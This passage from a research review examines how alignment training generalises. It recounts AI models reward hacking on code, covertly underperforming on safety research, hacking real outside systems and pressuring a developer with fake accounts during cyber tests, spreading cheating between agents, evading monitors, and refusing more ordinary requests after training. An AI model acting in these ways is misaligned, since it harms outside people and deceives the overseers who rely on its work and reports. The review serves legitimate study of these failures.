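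OpenAI describes the results as preliminary and lists several limits. The team tested only fictional scenarios, not demonstrations of good behaviour, descriptions of a spec or examples of reasoning about one, and mixed in no other data. The 340 million tokens may have been too few, since Tice's models had over 5 billion, and adding the documents during pretraining rather than afterwards might have had a more lasting effect. The researchers also didn't check whether the documents had taught the model to recognise tests or made its misbehaviour harder to monitor. Because they left out safety training, the results don't show how the documents would interact with it.

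These limits are consistent with Li's result. In Li's experiments, the documents explained a spec and the fine-tuning then demonstrated it, whereas OpenAI's later training was unrelated to the characters in the stories. This difference suggests that documents mainly change how a model interprets related examples, and do much less when no such examples follow.

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) supports this. It adapts Li's method to Gemini 3 Flash, a large commercial model. Fine-tuning on conversations that showed the desired traits helped on all four alignment tests, and midtraining helped on most of them, often adding to the gains from fine-tuning. But the team spent many weeks without success, and its early midtrained models got better at listing the traits without reliably showing them. Fine-tuning on conversations had pitfalls too.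 Examples meant to teach the model to ask for clarification of vague requests led it to do so even for "What is 1+1?"

### How much later training removes

Developers usually keep training a model after they have trained good behaviour into it, so De la Fuente and Conmy took two of Li's released models and trained them further on Qwen's own answers to harmless, generic instructions. The model that had only been fine-tuned lost up to 88% of its improvement on the agentic tests, while the model with midtraining lost up to 39%. They ran this once for each model, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference is large. The gap fits the view that training on documents changes something deeper than training on conversations does, although the midtrained model still lost some of its good behaviour even though the further training didn't discourage it.

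These effects seem to weaken more under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning. Baines and colleagues, who had trained models on a fictional charter for dispatching ships, repeated their experiment with a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model. After supervised fine-tuning on tasks where the charter and profit favoured the same choice, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points compared with a control. After reinforcement learning without reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both models mostly chose profit. The reward had never favoured profit over the charter, so the change must come from how the two methods train a model. When the models could reason, the charter-trained one sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still picked the cheaper crew.

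In another experiment, Baines and colleagues invented a dialect called Python 4 and described its eight unusual rules in documents, then fine-tuned models on code that used only four of them. As the fine-tuning went on, the models became less likely to follow the other four rules, which appeared only in the documents. If alignment works the same way, fine-tuning a model on demonstrations of only part of a constitution could make it less likely to follow the rest.

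### Harmless-looking data with harmful effects

In the cheese experiment, identical examples had different effects on models with different histories. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* instead found that copies of one model learned different things from examples that all looked harmless. The study compared the filtered tool-use records with records that kept their harmful steps, such as slowing down another user's program, and records that were harmless from the start. The table shows how often the Llama model later leaked confidential information in the agentic misalignment evaluation.

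| Fine-tuning data | Leaked |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Harmful steps removed | 24.6% |
| Harmful steps left in | 24.9% |

Removing the harmful steps made almost no difference. The instruction to write a badly behaved agent had apparently affected the rest of each record, perhaps in the choice or order of ordinary actions, though the study didn't establish how. The tool names contained no clues. A general loss of safety can't explain the pattern either, because results on several broad safety tests worsened by similar amounts for every dataset.

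The study used one model, with one prompt per scenario. Its records contained no reasoning, unlike those of most real agents. The fine-tuned models showed no scheming in a separate set of tests, so the damage was narrow. Even so, developers may not be able to make synthetic data safe by reading through it and deleting the bad parts.

### Is inner alignment basically solved?

Dearnaley (2025) gives the most optimistic reading of this work in *The Best Way to Align an LLM*. Researchers often divide alignment into an outer problem, specifying what an AI should value, and an inner problem, making a trained AI actually pursue it. Dearnaley thinks models already learn a detailed picture of human values from human text, which largely solves the outer problem. In his title, which he calls rather bold, he suggests that the inner problem may now be solved as well.

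He contrasts reinforcement learning with prediction. In reinforcement learning, the learner searches for whatever gets a high score, so it will exploit any flaw it finds in the rater, and a learner smarter than its rater will find flaws. A model trained to predict text has no rater to exploit. If 99% of its examples show good behaviour, it should behave well about 99% of the time in similar situations, and developers can catch much of the remaining bad behaviour by having several models check one another. He therefore proposes pretraining on many clearly labelled examples of good and bad behaviour, then asking the finished model for only the good kind. Alignment would then be a matter of curating data, which the industry already knows how to do.

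The 99% figure depends on the examples being informative. In the main experiment by Baines and colleagues, changing 2% of the fine-tuning examples was enough to override the charter, because the other 98% were equally consistent with profit. Pretraining may be less sensitive to such changes than fine-tuning, but the share of good examples is a poor guide when most of them don't distinguish good values from something else. Dearnaley accepts that behaviour is unpredictable in situations far enough from the data, though he expects more capable models to extrapolate better.

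A commenter raised a different objection, that the most powerful models may need reinforcement learning to become powerful. His example was an AI that invents an original business and builds it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without help, which would require a plan no one has thought of and so no one can supply as a training example. If reinforcement learning is the only way to get such abilities, advising developers to avoid it amounts to advising them not to build the system, and it would be misleading to call that a solution.

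Dearnaley replied that any rater good enough for reinforcement learning could instead label a large set of recorded attempts as good or bad, and a model could learn from those by prediction. The commenter answered that for truly new work the recorded attempts don't exist. Dearnaley agreed that complete records of how founders think would be impractical to gather, and suggested building assistants for chief executives first and learning from their use. Another commenter doubted that prediction is much safer, because examples chosen to please people could teach flattery just as ratings do. He also pointed out that an agent that keeps learning after training will form new goals, whatever values it started with.

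The objection about reinforcement learning has become stronger since 2025, because developers now depend on reinforcement learning for reasoning and agentic work. OpenAI's results and the Gemma experiment both suggest that it weakens what models have learned from documents. Dearnaley's proposal is more persuasive as a way to choose where that training starts. Kutasov and colleagues found that better-aligned starting models kept their lead through reinforcement learning that rewarded good behaviour, but nobody has shown that the lead survives large amounts of reinforcement learning aimed only at ability.

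## Rewarding good traits in one domain and testing in others

In most of the experiments described so far, reinforcement learning weakened good behaviour or at best preserved it. Training on bad medical advice makes a model worse in unrelated domains. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested whether rewarding good behaviour could make a model better in unrelated domains.

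### Fifteen traits in twelve domains

The team chose fifteen traits that it expected to be useful in almost any setting.

| Trait | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Keeps to the strongest claim the evidence supports |
| Metacognitive transparency | Shows its assumptions, doubts and corrections |
| Corrigibility | Accepts correction and shutdown, and preserves oversight |
| Downside-aware planning | Spots hazards early and acts in reversible steps |
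| Power-asymmetry awareness | Protects the weaker party's safety and freedom to act |
| Anti-hierarchy governance | Prefers open criteria to prestige or dominance |
| Universalizable fairness | Applies standards that would still look fair if the parties swapped places |
| Human-protective helpfulness | Solves the task without coercing or degrading anyone |
| Option-preserving patience | Considers delayed effects and keeps options open |
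| Constraint-honest pragmatism | Reaches the goal without quietly breaking the rules |
| Situational attunement | Gives help the user can use in their present state |
| De-escalatory firmness | Handles conflict calmly without giving in |
| Dense usefulness | Fits a lot of practical value into a short answer |
| Bounded initiative | Moves an unclear task forward in steps people can review |
| Controlled exploration | Generates different options, then settles on one |

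The last three are closer to competence than to ethics. The team presents the list as a starting point for experiments and leaves the choice of values for AI to wider public debate.

A language model wrote each training conversation from a description of one trait and one domain. The twelve domains were health, education, business, engineering operations, law and governance, mathematics, scientific research, national security, creative writing, art and music, multiplayer games, and AI research itself. A conversation about downside-aware planning might involve coming off a medication or a risky firmware update. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response and a description of the failures to avoid.

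These conversations made up 5% of the data in a reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI's standard training data made up the other 95%. The comparison model, called the compute-matched baseline, started from the same point and used the same amount of compute, but trained only on the standard data. Unlike the midtraining experiments, the trait training didn't first use synthetic documents to introduce the desired behaviour.

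On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607. Corrigibility, which scored lowest before training, rose from 0.264 to 0.468. The more important test used 53 evaluations that researchers had built independently of the trait data, covering deception, scheming, reward hacking, safety and health. The trait-trained model beat the baseline on 44 of them, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After correction for multiple comparisons, it was significantly better on 30 and significantly worse on three. The reported error bars reflect variation between test questions, not between training runs, so a second run could change some of the individual results.

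### From health conversations to code

One experiment used only health conversations for the 5%. The model did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. Fourteen of the gains were significant, and the average gain was 11.3 points. The model did significantly worse on one evaluation. On coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, the score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. A score for avoiding deception in the model's reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. A gain of 3.7 points on a general misalignment test wasn't significant. In a post about the study, Jagadeesh and colleagues say the health result initially surprised them.

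They also ran the reverse experiment, leaving health and science out of the trait conversations. That model still improved on health and mental-health evaluations, including some that used physicians' grading criteria.

Since the baseline was poor at avoiding cheating, the health training seems to have added something rather than restored earlier good behaviour. The gains also don't obviously shrink as the test moves away from medicine, whereas Li and colleagues found that the harm from narrow bad training declines with distance from the training data. The gains are hard to explain if a model learns only what to do in situations like its examples.

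However, the experiment changed the domain much more than the traits. A model rewarded for truthfulness about medicines and then tested for deception in code is being tested on much the same trait in a new subject. Jagadeesh and colleagues accept that many of their evaluations may depend on the same underlying tendencies as the training data, and consider this part of their hypothesis. A stricter test would reward only one trait, such as fairness, and measure whether the model also became less likely to cheat on coding tasks.

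### One trait or many

If one general trait produced good behaviour, models that did well on one alignment test should do well on the others. The team tested this using 33 evaluations and 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5. The average rank correlation between two evaluations was 0.107, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. That is more than chance would produce, since shuffling the scores gave averages between −0.019 and 0.029, but a model's rank on one test still barely predicts its rank on another picked at random. Adjusting for general ability lowered the average to 0.063.

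They also calculated the first principal component, the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation between models. It accounted for 28.2%, compared with 15% to 21% for shuffled scores.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) found a much stronger pattern. It tested 24 models from nine developers on 37 behaviours, using 904 scenarios with conflicting instructions or mounting pressure from a user. The average correlation between behaviours was 0.540, and the first component accounted for 60.2% of the variation. Self-preservation was the exception, with a slightly negative relation to the general factor.

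A simple calculation helps to interpret these figures. If every pair among k tests had the same correlation ρ, the first component would account for a share of

(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

This gives 55% for Petrova and Burden's figures, close to what they found, so one general factor describes their data fairly well. It gives about 13% for OpenAI's, less than half the reported share. Some of the excess is noise from having only 13 models. Much of the rest probably comes from groups of tests that measure nearly the same thing, such as two tests of sycophancy. However, two tests of reward hacking had little relation to each other, so that pattern wasn't consistent.

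The choice of models probably explains much of the difference between the studies. Petrova and Burden's best model passed 90% of scenarios and their worst 43%, and a developer that takes care over honesty probably takes care over manipulation and privacy as well. Petrova and Burden acknowledge that this could produce a general factor even if the behaviours were separate inside each model. Ability matters too, since the general factor correlated at 0.72 with a measure of capability. Comparing models from a single developer removes many of the differences between companies, and most of the general factor disappears.

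The weak correlations are consistent with the training result, because a reward for fifteen traits could improve many separate tendencies at once. Most of the 53 evaluations would then improve even if no single trait underlay them all. The evidence therefore supports a looser version of the structural account, in which good behaviour depends on several fairly general tendencies that developers can train together.

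### Simpler explanations for the gains

The improvement came from what the reward favoured rather than from practice with the difficult situations in the conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this by training a model on the same conversations but rewarding general helpfulness and following instructions. That model didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven of them.

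The trait-trained model might also have scored well by refusing more often. It refused 23.9% of prompts in the alignment evaluations, and the baseline refused 13.2%. Refusals in everyday chat rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, and in a test of emotional reliance on AI they rose from 7% to 40%. When the team counted only prompts that neither model had refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, with an average gain of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1.

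That average includes the seven tests of the trained traits, where the gain averaged 0.20, compared with 0.06 on the other thirteen. On tests of scheming, deceptive reasoning, deception about images and compliance with OpenAI's model spec, the difference was below 0.02 in either direction. Refusals can't explain the overall result, but they may explain much of the improvement on those four tests. Removing every prompt that either model refused also removes many of the hardest cases, so the remaining comparison may understate the gain.

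A third possibility is that the model had learned to recognise tests. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real use of OpenAI's products, which look less like tests. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these, but the average gain across the 16 was 3.6 points. The gain on the other 37 must have averaged about 11.5 points, since the overall average was 9.1. Recognising tests could explain part of that gap, or ordinary conversations may leave less room for improvement. For a developer deciding whether to use the method, 3.6 points is probably the more realistic estimate.

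The trait-trained model was also more capable than the baseline. It scored 30.5% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic software engineering, compared with the baseline's 23.4%, and 4.7 points higher on graduate-level science questions. This is reassuring, but replacing 5% of the data with conversations about fairness and caution wouldn't normally make a model much better at programming. Perhaps traits such as careful planning and bounded initiative help with any long task. If so, some of the gains on alignment tests may also come from better work rather than better values.

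The team measured cheating on impossible coding tasks again in a separate check of whether other models could detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning. The baseline and the model trained in all twelve domains both cheated in just under half of cases, which is a further reason for caution about the coding result. Scheming and deceptive tool use did fall sharply in that check, and misbehaviour became no harder to detect.

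### Harmful instructions and harmful fine-tuning

Good behaviour is more useful if it survives attempts to remove it. Jagadeesh and colleagues began each conversation with instructions for the model to play a particular character, then averaged its scores over five health and mental-health evaluations.

| Instruction | Baseline | Trait-trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Give bad medical advice | 0.144 | 0.336 |
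| Give forbidden mental-health answers | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Give careful medical advice | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The bad medical character lowered the baseline's score by 0.251 points and the trait-trained model's by 0.119. The helpful character raised both models' scores by about the same amount, so the training hadn't just made the model ignore instructions. But health was one of the training domains, and the team had asked for training scenarios with adversarial framing, so the model may have practised resisting something similar. The experiment doesn't show whether it would resist an instruction to cheat or deceive in an unfamiliar domain.

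The team then fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, the kind of training that causes emergent misalignment. The table shows how far each score fell.

| Evaluation | Model without reinforcement learning | Trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Model spec compliance | 0.27 | 0.16 |

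The trait-trained model learned to give bad medical advice almost as readily, but the damage spread much less. On its own, this would be strong evidence that the trait was durable, since Wang and colleagues had found that GPT-4o's safety training barely protected it against the same kind of fine-tuning.

The comparison has a serious flaw, however. The model in the first column had gone through no reinforcement learning, whereas the trait-trained model had gone through a full run, 95% of it on standard data. Large amounts of reinforcement learning may make any existing behaviour harder to change. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this, but Khursheed and colleagues later cite the result without the caveat, describing it as a comparison with a compute-matched baseline. OpenAI could settle the question by fine-tuning the real compute-matched baseline, which it already has, on the same bad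 advice.

### Rewarding a model for breaking its rules

Khursheed and colleagues deliberately rewarded misbehaviour in their November 2026 study of GPT-OSS-20B, which none of OpenAI's experiments did. They first gave the model a character in three stages: training on synthetic documents about a constitution, fine-tuning on answers that followed it, and reinforcement learning in which a judge checked each answer against it. They then rewarded the model for breaking a rule it had learned.

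In one experiment, each harmful request appeared twice in training, once in its original form and once rewritten as a mathematics problem. Training rewarded full answers to the rewritten version and penalised answers to the original. Before this training, GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers to 8.1% of new rewritten requests, while the versions with a trained character did so for at most 1.4%. The character slowed the rise in harmful answers at first, but after 120 steps those versions gave harmful answers 85% to 91% of the time, compared with 92% for the original model. They still refused almost all requests in their original form.

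The researchers also rewarded models for following the constitution on every prompt except the rewritten harmful ones. After 60 steps, the versions with a trained character gave harmful answers to 16% to 32% of rewritten requests, compared with 67% for the original model under the same rewards. Their rate rose to between 57% and 73% after 120 steps. Putting the constitution back into the prompt of a model that had already changed restored only a small part of its refusals.

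One control makes the source of the protection unclear. The team removed the rule against harm from a constitution and repeated all the training. The resulting model still gave harmful answers to less than 1% of rewritten requests at the start and to 58.7% after 60 steps, which is within the range for models that had learned the rule. The structural explanation is that rules about honesty and not gaming evaluations had produced a more general reluctance to do harm. But almost any extra training might also make a model slower to change, and OpenAI's fine-tuning result has the same ambiguity.

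### Cheating on code

In the second experiment, the researchers trained models on programming tasks whose grading could be exploited, and measured how often the models cheated on new tasks where the tests contradicted the instructions, so that an honest solution couldn't pass. The original model's rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38%. A version whose constitution assigned its rules without deriving them reached 52% on average, and one whose constitution derived its rules from loyalty to America reached 13%. Repeated runs varied so much that the researchers don't treat this gap as a real difference between the two constitutions.

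They then devoted about a quarter of the training to questions about the constitution, including some about not gaming a measure of success. This didn't reduce cheating on code, but it did reduce cheating on simple text tasks whose prompts described an exploitable grading rule. On those tasks, the two models trained on constitution questions cheated 26% and 24% of the time, compared with 37% when ordinary chat replaced those questions.

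This looks very different from OpenAI's result, where training on data that was 5% health conversations reduced cheating on code. The models and methods differ, but the most likely explanation is what the rest of the training rewarded. OpenAI's standard data wasn't designed to reward cheating, so a general tendency learned from health conversations could still affect how the model handled code. In Khursheed's experiment, every programming task could reward cheating directly, and what the model learned from conversations had no visible effect on those tasks, as we would expect from Bushnaq's argument.

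Khursheed and colleagues describe their set-up as deliberately artificial. Half the prompts in the first experiment used the mathematical disguise, and every environment in the second was open to cheating. Ordinary training would contain far fewer such rewards, but we don't know how few would be harmless. In the ship-dispatching experiment by Baines and colleagues, the 2% of examples that overrode the charter also made the model choose charter-approved crews less often as their price rose. Without those examples, price made little difference.

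A learned character can also make misbehaviour harder to notice. On one set of impossible programming tasks, a small monitoring model that couldn't see the reasoning caught 86% of the original model's cheating, but 61% of the cheating by versions with a trained character. On a second set, all three monitors caught less of the trained versions' cheating. The gap mostly disappeared on the tasks in the second set where every model had cheated. The trained versions had cheated on tasks where cheating was harder to spot, rather than learning to disguise a given cheat.

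### Which parts of the character lasted

Behaviour that the new rewards didn't directly oppose often survived. After being trained to answer disguised harmful requests, the original model lied more on an honesty test, while the versions with a trained character lied hardly any more than before.

Two harmless preferences in the constitutions provide a cleaner test, since GPT-OSS-20B had neither to begin with. One was for six cheeses common in America over six European ones, and the other was for America and its companies. The cheese preference mostly survived, but the preference for America often faded, even when Khursheed and colleagues trained the models on ordinary bug-fixing tasks that neither conflicted with the constitution nor invited cheating. Before that training, the models almost always chose the American company over a foreign one. Afterwards, they did so 59.5% or 77.0% of the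 time, depending on the constitution.

In one of the constitutions, the model's cheese preference was supposed to follow from its loyalty to America. But this specific preference usually outlasted the more general loyalty. If the model had organised its preferences as the constitution described, losing the loyalty should have weakened the cheese preference too. The model could give the reason when asked, but its choice of cheese doesn't seem to have depended much on that reason.

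## Frontier models in unfamiliar situations during 2026

Khursheed and colleagues had to design rewards to wear down a trained character. In 2026 the strongest models also encountered situations that nobody had designed for them, some by accident. Bad conduct in an unfamiliar situation can have several causes. Training may have covered nothing like it. The model may have decent values but misjudge the facts, for example by mistaking a real system for a simulated one. Another drive, such as the drive to finish a task, may outweigh its values. Or the model may apply a general value where its developers didn't want it applied. The statistical account predicts failures where training coverage is missing, while applying a value too broadly fits the structural account better. The other two causes are compatible with both.

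### Security tests that reached real systems

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into outsiders' computer systems. All four began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve hidden data from a practice system. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left the connection open. No prompt specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. As is usual in such tests, Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that block cyberattacks in its released models. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. A search of about 481 million other transcripts found nothing as serious.

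The models went wrong in different ways. After failing against its assigned target, a fictional company, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name and attacked that instead. When researchers paused the run and questioned the model, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that the model had authorisation. To learn which belief mattered, they edited the transcript and let the model continue. In unedited replays, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. Adding evidence that the company was a long-established business only lowered the rate to 67%. A notice on the company's system forbidding access lowered it to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read information. A note from the operator lowered the rate to zero.

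Opus 4.7 therefore seems to have had a fairly general rule against unauthorised access, which it followed once it recognised that the rule applied. The structural account predicts this pattern, and the model failed mostly because it misjudged the circumstances. But it raised the question of permission unprompted in only 1.5% of replays, and a rule it checks so rarely offers little protection over a long task.

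In another incident, an unreleased research model lost its target when the set-up shut down the target machine. The model used about 50,000 tokens considering whether the internet it could reach was real, decided that it was a replica, and broke into a neighbouring system. It stopped after recognising the name of a real company, but it stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that point. When the researchers added an instruction that let the model end the exercise without penalty if the set-up had failed, it always gave up within four turns of losing its target. A drive to finish the task explains the model's behaviour better than indifference to harm, since it dropped the task when it had a legitimate way to do so.

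### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

Anthropic considers the incident with Claude Mythos 5 the most serious. The model published a harmful package in a public software repository and used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as simulated. In July, Anthropic concluded that the model attacked because it believed this, but has since withdrawn that explanation.

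When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the run one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. This suggests it could recognise a real system, but not reliably while working on its task. Changing its stated view also wasn't enough to change its conduct. Just before it committed to its plan, stronger evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it said the internet was, or might be, real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without that evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live stopped the original plan, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

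Reminders of the task's limits quickly lost much of their effect. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in July. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an outside developer's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the developer into accepting it. AISI says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no real-world harm resulted.

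The test conditions were permissive. AISI had given the models internet access on purpose and turned off cyber safeguards, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that nobody had told them to avoid the internet. Cyber Daily adds that AISI had misconfigured the tasks so that they had no apparent solution, and hadn't thought that models with alignment training needed to be told explicitly not to deceive outsiders.

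In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools. They edited the summary that the model works from when a task outgrows its memory, adding up to 16 clarifications, such as that the developer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation. When asked, with about four clarifications, it said more often than not that continuing would be out of bounds and harm a real person. When allowed to continue with all 16, it still carried on the attack in all 25 runs. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25.

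Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This gap between the models' answers and their actions depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the developer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may have generalised better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. That would be a gap in training coverage, as the statistical account predicts. Kutasov and colleagues similarly found that chat-based safety training didn't carry over well to agents. But AISI couldn't test the suggestion because it had no access to information about Mythos 5's training.

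There is also good evidence of a competing drive to finish. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the developer was real. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the developer was an AI agent, though many human developers keep such files. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, and Mythos 5 used more of them than less capable Claude models did. Honest mistakes should sometimes have pointed the other way, so the misjudgement looks partly like a product of the drive to finish.

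It is unclear whether the model in any sense believed its own argument. In 19% of the actions where its reasoning called the environment simulated, Anthropic's tools for interpreting the model's internal activity found signs that the environment was real. These tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

### What Mythos 5's training left out

Anthropic has more direct evidence about coverage from two versions of Mythos 5 that it trained. One version practised on tasks that researchers had made impossible, and was rewarded on them only for accepting failure without trying to get round the obstacle. Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have released the other version, which it chose because staff found it more usable and alignment tests showed only a small difference between the two.

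In a later experiment, the company took a copy of Mythos 5 from partway through reinforcement learning and continued its training with a wider range of alignment tasks. Biased reasoning in simulated scenarios, scored from 1 to 10 with 10 the worst, averaged 5.2 at the starting point, 4.1 in the released model and 2.8 in the copy. The range of tasks clearly mattered, but the extra tasks helped without reproducing each incident, so the model probably learned something broader about when to stop.

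Bad behaviour learned in training can also generalise to new situations. Anthropic simulated a simplified version of an incident in which OpenAI models attacked another company. None of eight production Claude models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained on tasks that encourage cheating did so in 38% of runs.

Both organisations also built simulated security exercises to see whether models would act against outsiders. In each of its 100 scenarios, AISI gave the model a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts, then counted how often it tried to deliver harmful code to someone else. A model could solve Anthropic's exercises only by going outside the permitted systems, and the company counted any severely harmful action, including faking an identity.

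| Model | AISI: tried to deliver harmful code | Anthropic: any severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | not tested |

The newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, although in Anthropic's figures for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 the result depends a lot on the scenario and on what counts as harm. A low rate can also be due to practical obstacles. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 held back in AISI's test, their reasoning was mainly about such obstacles, while the other models' reasoning was mainly that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds.

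The newer Claude models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. AISI therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better values and how much from recognising the test. Suspicion can also make a model behave worse. GPT-6 Astra correctly said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might have been more careful with real ones. In Anthropic's version, every model that did serious harm had said that something about the situation was fake.

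### Poor work on safety research

OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra did worse on matched coding tasks when the prompt presented them as safety research than when it presented them as capabilities research, and that the model didn't disclose this (*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, November 2026).

Lack of ability can't explain the difference, because the tasks were matched. The drop coincided with ethical doubts about the work, which included tasks such as teaching models to evade monitors. Of the 2026 cases, this is the best candidate for a general value producing unwanted results. A model that objects to making AI systems harder to monitor could object even when the purpose is to improve monitoring. OpenAI says that openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right.

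But a general commitment to honesty should have led the model to refuse openly, and it didn't. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI couldn't find the exact cause. Training may have strengthened the model's objection or taught it that poor work is penalised less than refusal. Training may also have included few examples of how to object to legitimate research. Offering the model an explicit way to decline, as Anthropic did with its research model, would be an informative test. If the gap disappeared, the problem would lie less in the value than in how the model had learned to act on it.

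### Cheating that spreads between agents

Most alignment training concerns one model and one user, but developers now run agents in large groups. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Sumer Vaid reports that agents that rarely cheated when working alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

Seeing a cheat rejected did little to stop the agents from cheating, so the example itself seems to have mattered more than what happened to the cheat. This counts against the explanation that the agents misjudged their circumstances. An accepted cheat is some evidence that the person who set the task doesn't mind, but a rejected one should have discouraged them. The agents also went on cheating in new tasks, so seeing one cheat changed more than how they handled a particular problem.

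On the persona account, the model treats a teammate's conduct as evidence about what sort of agent belongs in the group, and adjusts its character to match. The statistical account is that training contained too few cases of colleagues behaving badly. Vaid's results fit both explanations. On either account, good behaviour that looks stable in one agent can depend heavily on how the agents around it behave.

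### Good behaviour only where training rewards it

A model can behave well in training and badly elsewhere without planning to. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a model as a mixture of policies, where a policy is a complete way of responding to prompts:

π(y|x) = w₁π₁(y|x) + w₂π₂(y|x) + …

The weights w add up to 1. A conditional policy behaves differently in different settings. If reinforcement learning changes only the weights, it shifts weight towards the policies that earn the most reward in the training setting, regardless of how they behave in other settings.

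Suppose a model is a mixture of three policies, with invented numbers. Suppose also that each policy writes recognisably different answers and that training uses the KL penalty from RLHF. The best new weights are then

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(average reward / β)

With β = 0.05, a lead of 0.1 in average reward multiplies a policy's odds by e², or about 7.4.

| Policy | Weight before | Reward in training | Good conduct elsewhere | Weight after |
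|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good in both settings | 50% | 0.80 | 80% | 40% |
| Good only where rewarded | 10% | 0.90 | 10% | 60% |
| Mediocre in both | 40% | 0.40 | 40% | under 0.1% |

The average reward rises from 0.65 to 0.86, so training looks successful, but good conduct outside the training setting falls from 57% to 38%. No policy has changed, and none needs to represent that it is in training.

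The result depends on the small lead in reward. If the second policy had also earned 0.80, the policy that is good in both settings would have ended with a weight of 83%, and good conduct elsewhere would have risen to 68%. The policies' initial weights decide such ties. Barzdukas and colleagues also prove that, without the KL penalty, any policy with less than the highest reward eventually loses all its weight. They show that among policies tied for the highest reward, the one that starts ahead pulls further ahead, so a good starting point matters more than its initial share suggests.

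Their experiment used two policies called Alice and Bob. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to follow each policy about half the time. Alice correctly answered multiple-choice questions labelled A and refused otherwise identical questions labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. After reinforcement learning on A questions alone, the model almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions. The model could still answer B questions, but training had selected a policy that refused them.

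In another version, the researchers labelled tasks with years. Training the model on tasks labelled 2025 improved it on those tasks, but it still did badly on tasks labelled 2026 and 2027. Further training on the 2026 tasks didn't help with the 2027 ones. A developer who kept correcting the model on each year's tasks would still have a model that did badly on the next year's.

The researchers created the conditional policies by fine-tuning, and say that natural failures may look quite different. The experiment proves that this kind of failure is possible, but it doesn't show that this explains Mythos 5's behaviour. Mythos 5's actions did differ from its answers in a similar way, but a strong drive to finish tasks would produce the same pattern.

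### Does alignment training select for conditional compliance?

Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* that this kind of selection is built into alignment training. They say a reward can teach a rule only as a penalty for breaking it. An agent negotiating a deal should treat a confidential message as unavailable, however much disclosing it would help, but training can only penalise disclosure, and a large enough gain can outweigh the penalty.

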